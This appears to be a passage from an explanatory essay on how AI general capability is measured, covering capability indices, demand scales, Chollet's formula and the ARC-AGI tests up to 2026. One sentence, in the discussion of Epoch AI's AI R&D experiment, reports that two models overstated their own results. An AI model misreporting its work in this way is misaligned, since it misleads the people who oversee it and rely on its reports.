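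The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values were chosen arbitrarily and, unlike IQs, are not defined relative to a human population. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, since a model might perform at a level of 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

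The method assumes a single capability, so its results can't be evidence that one exists. They do show that a single number leaves out a moderate amount of the variation in scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for 71 percent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

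*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection, that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But someone could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of the curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would keep their ranking, but claims about the speed of progress might no longer hold. For example, Ho and colleagues' finding that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in pace around April 2024 depends on equal intervals meaning equal progress.

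The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though models had answered no new questions. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless consider stitching a sound basis for extrapolating AI progress, and it is clearly better than any single benchmark for following a trend over many years.

### One ability, or many that developers improve together

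The same data can show whether there is a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributed substantially to it had a positive weight. This share is smaller than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied, ranging from graduate-level science questions to computer games.

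The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks where a model operates a computer or works through a long job on its own, and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was at the low end.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them. The second component of the scores is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this did not also make its models excellent at mathematics.

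Testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained for would be a good way to tell these possibilities apart, but this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. The 2026 version of the C-test comes fairly close, since its sequences were new, and its scores broadly agreed with the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the models tested differed so much in strength that nearly any hard test would have put them in a similar order.

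In the deep world, progress in mathematics and programming should also bring progress in jobs that have no training data. In the contingent world, AI systems could still become good at almost everything, but only while developers kept paying for each improvement.

### Measuring a model without a population

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the population problem, in which the factors found depend on which models are tested. They point out that as the set of language models changed, the factors found in them changed within months, from Burnell and colleagues' three factors to Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Their method derives a model's abilities from its own answers, so adding or removing other models doesn't change the result.

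Researchers wrote 18 scales that describe what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with worked examples at every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

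To measure a model's ability in one area, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other, and plot the model's success rate against the level demanded. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B's ability is 4.3. Adding hundreds of harder questions would lower the model's average score but hardly change its estimated ability.

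The scores of 15 models did not rise evenly across abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, including some small ones that knew relatively little, gained on logic, mathematics and social understanding. But the social understanding result is based on only about 300 questions.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They measured how well it predicted using AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

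| Questions | AUROC, averaged over 15 models |
|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 |

The team trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It matched the method on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, and much further on new benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, says in *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The paper itself reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

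This is better evidence of usefulness than any percentage of variance, because the predictor was tested on questions not used to build it. It does not show that models have 18 separate abilities, because many of the demands often occurred together in the questions, and six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them. The strongest model in the study was o1, from 2024, and on new benchmarks, predictions worsened most for reasoning models, so someone would have to repeat the study on current systems before relying on it.

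### Scoring machines on the abilities of people

Another approach, used by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. This theory, which grew out of a century of factor analysis, arranges abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Krakauer summarises the paper's definition of an artificial general intelligence as one that is at least as versatile and as good at mental tasks as a well-educated adult.

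Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted them equally, and tested models on tasks for each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics and at reading and writing, but scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so their totals are a poor guide to current systems. The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the totals because they show particular weaknesses that a developer could work on.

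The main difficulty, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo described, is that psychologists identified broad cognitive abilities by seeing which tests correlate in people, and machines' abilities need not divide up the same way. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of these abilities in 591 models and did not find them as separate factors. Knowledge merged with reading and writing into a single factor, while mathematics and fluid reasoning formed no factors of their own. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of their scales because they considered these human categories uninformative about AI systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues included both.

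The definition can reasonably be defended as a checklist of what an educated adult can do, which doesn't have to match the structure of the machine. But this defense makes the equal weights hard to justify. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 percent, yet it could not learn a new job over several weeks. Its score would poorly reflect its usefulness to an employer, who might prefer a system that scored 70 percent on every ability.

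### Performance outside tests

Human IQ scores matter because they predict things other than IQ scores. Ho and colleagues began to test whether the same is true for machines by comparing their capability estimates with models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The capability estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. This supports combining benchmarks, but the tasks used to measure time horizons are also tests, and the models again came from many different years.

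In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude. A computer checked every step. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude can't have been recalling a known solution.

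The proof is also a reason for caution when using profiles to make predictions. A year earlier, weakness in advanced mathematics helped distinguish Claude models from the rest. Anyone who used that profile to predict which company's model would help prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably have chosen a different company.

The other result, reported in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), was a failure. Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The two models' similar, very high scores on TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles would not have predicted that both would fall so far short, or that their results would differ so much.

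Neither result refutes a general factor. Correlations show how models compare with one another, not whether any of them can do a task. If ten models achieved between 1 and 15 percent of the human gain, in exactly the order of their benchmark scores, the correlation would be perfect even though all ten had failed. This seriously limits the use of a capability index to forecast when AI will be able to take over a particular kind of work. A demand scale could in principle do better because it compares the model with the task, but somebody would first have to rate the demands of inventing a training method.

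The two cases are also too different to compare. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early work, while Epoch AI's models had to find their own direction. Alpöge's case was a success that became famous, but Epoch AI's was a planned experiment that would have been published whether or not the models succeeded. A proper test would be to give the same unsolved research problems to a dozen models of similar age and training compute, and see whether those with higher benchmark scores made more progress.

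The problems would have to be new. Two later models in Epoch AI's study already knew of the human method, and they did better than the first two without fully solving the task. Someone other than the models would also have to judge the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both overstated theirs.

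## Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and the ARC tests

If a model already knows a research method, its use of the method doesn't show whether it could have invented it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) builds a definition of intelligence around this problem. He argues that high skill at a known task is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by programming in what they know about the task or by supplying unlimited training data.

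One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

A lookup table like Block's could in principle do the same if it handled each new situation by copying the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would never get better at dealing with anything unfamiliar.

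Chollet thinks people are right to assume that a human chess champion is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the champion must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program shows only that its engineers had such an ability.

### The formula

Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. The learner trains on a task and then outputs a *skill program*, which faces new situations without further help. Skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the learner. For each task, the learner earns:

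value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A learner's intelligence is the average of this quantity over the tasks in a chosen *scope*. The tester decides how much each task is worth and what level of skill counts as solving it. If a learner succeeds in only half of its possible courses of training, the other half count as zero.

The other three parts are fractions of the information in the *solution*, the shortest program that reaches the required skill. *Priors* are the fraction that the learner's initial state already contains. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to this fraction.

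*Experience* is the relevant information in training that is new to the learner, added up step by step. If the learner fails to absorb an example and has to see it again, the same information counts twice.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that is still missing when the learner's initial state is combined with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Suppose the training data label −0.75 false and 0.15 true. The shortest program might be "true if above zero", which fails if the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly.

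If the simplest rule that fits the training data keeps working after training, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the learner's score. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is such a task. Most C-test items are too, because the C-test accepts only sequences whose simplest rule has no close rival. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that looked useless in the past. Solomonoff induction partly does this, since it keeps every program that fits the data, not just the shortest.

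### Equal skill from unequal experience

Suppose a solution contains 100 bits, and three systems reach the same skill. Two learners start with 20 of the bits and get the other 80 from eight examples, at ten bits each. The fast learner needs to see each example only once. The slow one needs to see each example six times, so during training it sees 480 bits that it has not yet learned. The third system's programmers built in 90 of the 100 bits.

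| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 | At most 0.1 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 0.6 | 0.12 | At most 0.1 |

The fast learner, the slow learner and the pre-programmed system would all get the same mark on an ordinary test. Chollet's formula gives the fast learner five times as much credit as the slow one, and gives the pre-programmed system the least. The pre-programmed system's priors and experience add up to the same total as the fast learner's, but it scores lower because its programmers left it almost nothing to generalise.

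### Chollet and the Legg–Hutter measure

Chollet accepts that Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition covers both achieving goals and doing so in a wide range of environments, and he uses the same mathematics of program length. But he rejects their aim of an absolute scale, arguing that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and scores on these activities would correlate, but no human body can survive on the surface of Venus. Human minds are also specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. He concludes that a tester must first choose a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can currently assess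 meaningfully.

Like Legg and Hutter, he leaves computing time out of the formula, although he lists computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

His measure is no easier to calculate than theirs. All three fractions depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and a tester would first need the shortest solution to every task. Chollet suggests that AI researchers could optimise a "computable approximation" of the formula, but he doesn't supply one. He also thinks fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

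### The coloured grids

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker sees a new first grid and has to work out the second, including its size. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. In the original version, the test-taker had three attempts, and one wrong cell made an answer wrong.

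In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In a simple version, the first input grid might have a red bar in column 2 and a blue block in column 8, and the output grid might have the bar in column 7. The rule could be "move red five columns to the right", "put red in column 7" or "move red until it touches blue". In the next pair of grids, the red bar starts in row 1, directly above a blue block in row 5, and ends in row 4. Only the last rule fits both pairs. If the test grid has red in column 10 and blue in column 3, red should end in column 4.

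Solving this puzzle requires knowing that a group of cells can be an object and that objects can move and touch. Chollet limits the assumed knowledge to four kinds that psychologists think infants have or soon develop: objects and basic physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. People wrote most of them by hand because a developer might figure out how a puzzle-generating program worked. The original 1,000 puzzles included 200 that Chollet kept private.

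### ARC-AGI-1

The original test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Three people with high IQs tried it separately, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, people need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying a huge number of ways to combine hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Larger language models trained on more text barely improved scores.

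In December 2024 Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost initially estimated at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 percent. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the test as nearly saturated, so it no longer separates the best models.

Partial scores have become extremely cheap to achieve. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles alone. The 67 cents covered all 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, or about a sixth of a cent per puzzle.

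### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles take several steps of reasoning and involve rules that apply in sequence and symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve every one. Participants took about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on the first version.

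The 2025 competition winner reached only 24 percent. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. These systems ran offline on limited hardware. The competition limited computing to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains how another leading entry scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. A further step inspected and revised the answers. Chollet had sketched a similar program-writing solver in 2019. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

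ARC-AGI-2 is effectively solved too, and 2026 was the last year of its competition.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition.

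Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, and a typical person would score lower.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human baseline comes from the middle of those who finished the level, or just above it. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25 percent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, later levels count for more, and thinking between moves does not lower the score. A score of 63 percent could therefore mean that an agent finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or that it matched people on some levels and failed others.

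When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 percent. Part of the problem was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

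ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning. The scores for the later models come from Faisal, and the costs per game divide ARC Prize's totals by 55:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, about $475 a game | 99.9%, about $342 a game |
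| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter described by ARC Prize lets a model remember its earlier reasoning, as human players do, without giving it hints about the games. This counts against the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, which dismisses the higher score obtained with the adapter. That score is the better guide to what a complete system can do, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions.

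The foundation said an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human action efficiency on private games it had never seen. GPT-6.2 Astra has done this on the semi-private set with the adapter, but no model has done it with the standard harness. The best offline competition entry scored 72.56 percent, so the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

Human testers earned $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per solved game. GPT-6 Astra's cheaper result cost more than fifteen times as much.

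### What a high score shows

Chollet predicted in 2019 that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He pointed out that people's scores on similar tests predict their success at other mental tasks. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reject extending this inference from humans to machines. Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the 1970s hope that chess programs would lead to broad abilities. He also acknowledged that nobody had established ARC's validity.

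The foundation argues that the tests have since shown predictive power. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard as language models grew, but scores rose when reasoning models arrived, and these models soon did useful work as programmers. This is good evidence that the test detected something important, although it is a single case. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were a less reliable sign of weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it did badly on the test's games until OpenAI changed two settings.

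The meaning of a high score also depends on who built the system and why. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. The competition winners also built their systems for ARC. By Chollet's argument, part of the intelligence behind such scores belongs to the engineers. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is more informative because the model does many other kinds of work.

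Even so, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. A grid puzzle usually tests the inferred rule on just one new grid. *PotARCin* proposes testing whether a model can reuse the rule in closely related problems.

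A more basic problem is that ARC scores omit most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. Vakde's network learned from about a thousand puzzles, while GPT-6.2 Astra trained on an enormous amount of other material. The larger model is far more skilled, but we can't tell which learns more efficiently because nobody has measured how much relevant information each received. In 2019 Chollet advised against using a test like this on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. His advice would exclude every large language model.

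*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. But cost per puzzle doesn't account for what a system learned beforehand. ARC-AGI-3's action count comes closer to Chollet's idea of experience, but it covers only what happens during the game.

### Training on similar puzzles

The foundation believes that training on ARC-like puzzles has inflated scores on the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is a chain of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt showed the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC files do.

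A developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. The model can write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, the model has little left to work out during the test. This problem is subtler than the memorisation of answers to public IQ questions.

In Chollet's terms, such training raises the model's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty. The model has the skill, but the score is weaker evidence of how it would learn something different. To address this, the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and different in kind. It also does not count scores on the public games.

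An early experiment supports this policy, since help aimed at particular games did not carry over to others. Researchers built harnesses around a few public games and then tried them on others. With such a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

The rise from 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent between March and September 2026 is harder to interpret. Better memory explains part of it, and the models also improved, but outsiders can't see how much their developers trained them on similar games. The private games were new to the models, so the models are unlikely to have copied stored answers.

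### Human priors

ARC is human-centred by design, which Chollet considers necessary for a fair comparison. A system that lacks the prior knowledge ARC is built on starts at a disadvantage, and so might an intelligent animal or machine with very different senses. Its low score would show that it wasn't good at learning human-like tasks, which is all ARC is meant to measure.

Oldenburg and colleagues place ARC with the Legg–Hutter measure on the realist side of their spectrum, because ARC ranks different systems on one scale. But Chollet's definition is closer to the middle, because it allows a ranking only within a chosen scope, and he says the value of one scope over another is subjective.

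The list of priors may also be wrong. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled what people know innately. ARC-AGI-3's designers avoided resemblances to existing games, but the people they tested in San Francisco had presumably come across levels, lives and arrow keys before, so the human baseline probably reflects some learned knowledge.

### Progress or a moving target

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test chosen this way is bound to make current machines look bad, as with the CAPTCHAs that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo discuss. The foundation accepts that its target changes as AI improves, because it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. On this view, the series should end when nobody can find new tasks that people learn more efficiently than machines.

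Chollet replied to the older complaint that people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. He said that these critics confuse the process of learning with the skills it produces. His reply works for chess but is less convincing for ARC, which he designed to test the learning process.

The change to games has a better defence. In 2019, years before any system came close to solving ARC-AGI-1, Chollet listed its right-or-wrong scoring as a weakness. He wanted an interactive test that would measure how much feedback a system needed to solve a task reliably. ARC-AGI-3 partly follows that plan, so it is a better measure as well as a harder test.

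A failure on the latest version is weak evidence about what AI will be unable to do a year later. In its April 2026 paper, the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Five months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test innovation, so this result doesn't refute that part of the claim.

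ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test invention with tasks that require new ideas. Its designers will have to find tasks that ordinary people can solve in a short session but the best models cannot.
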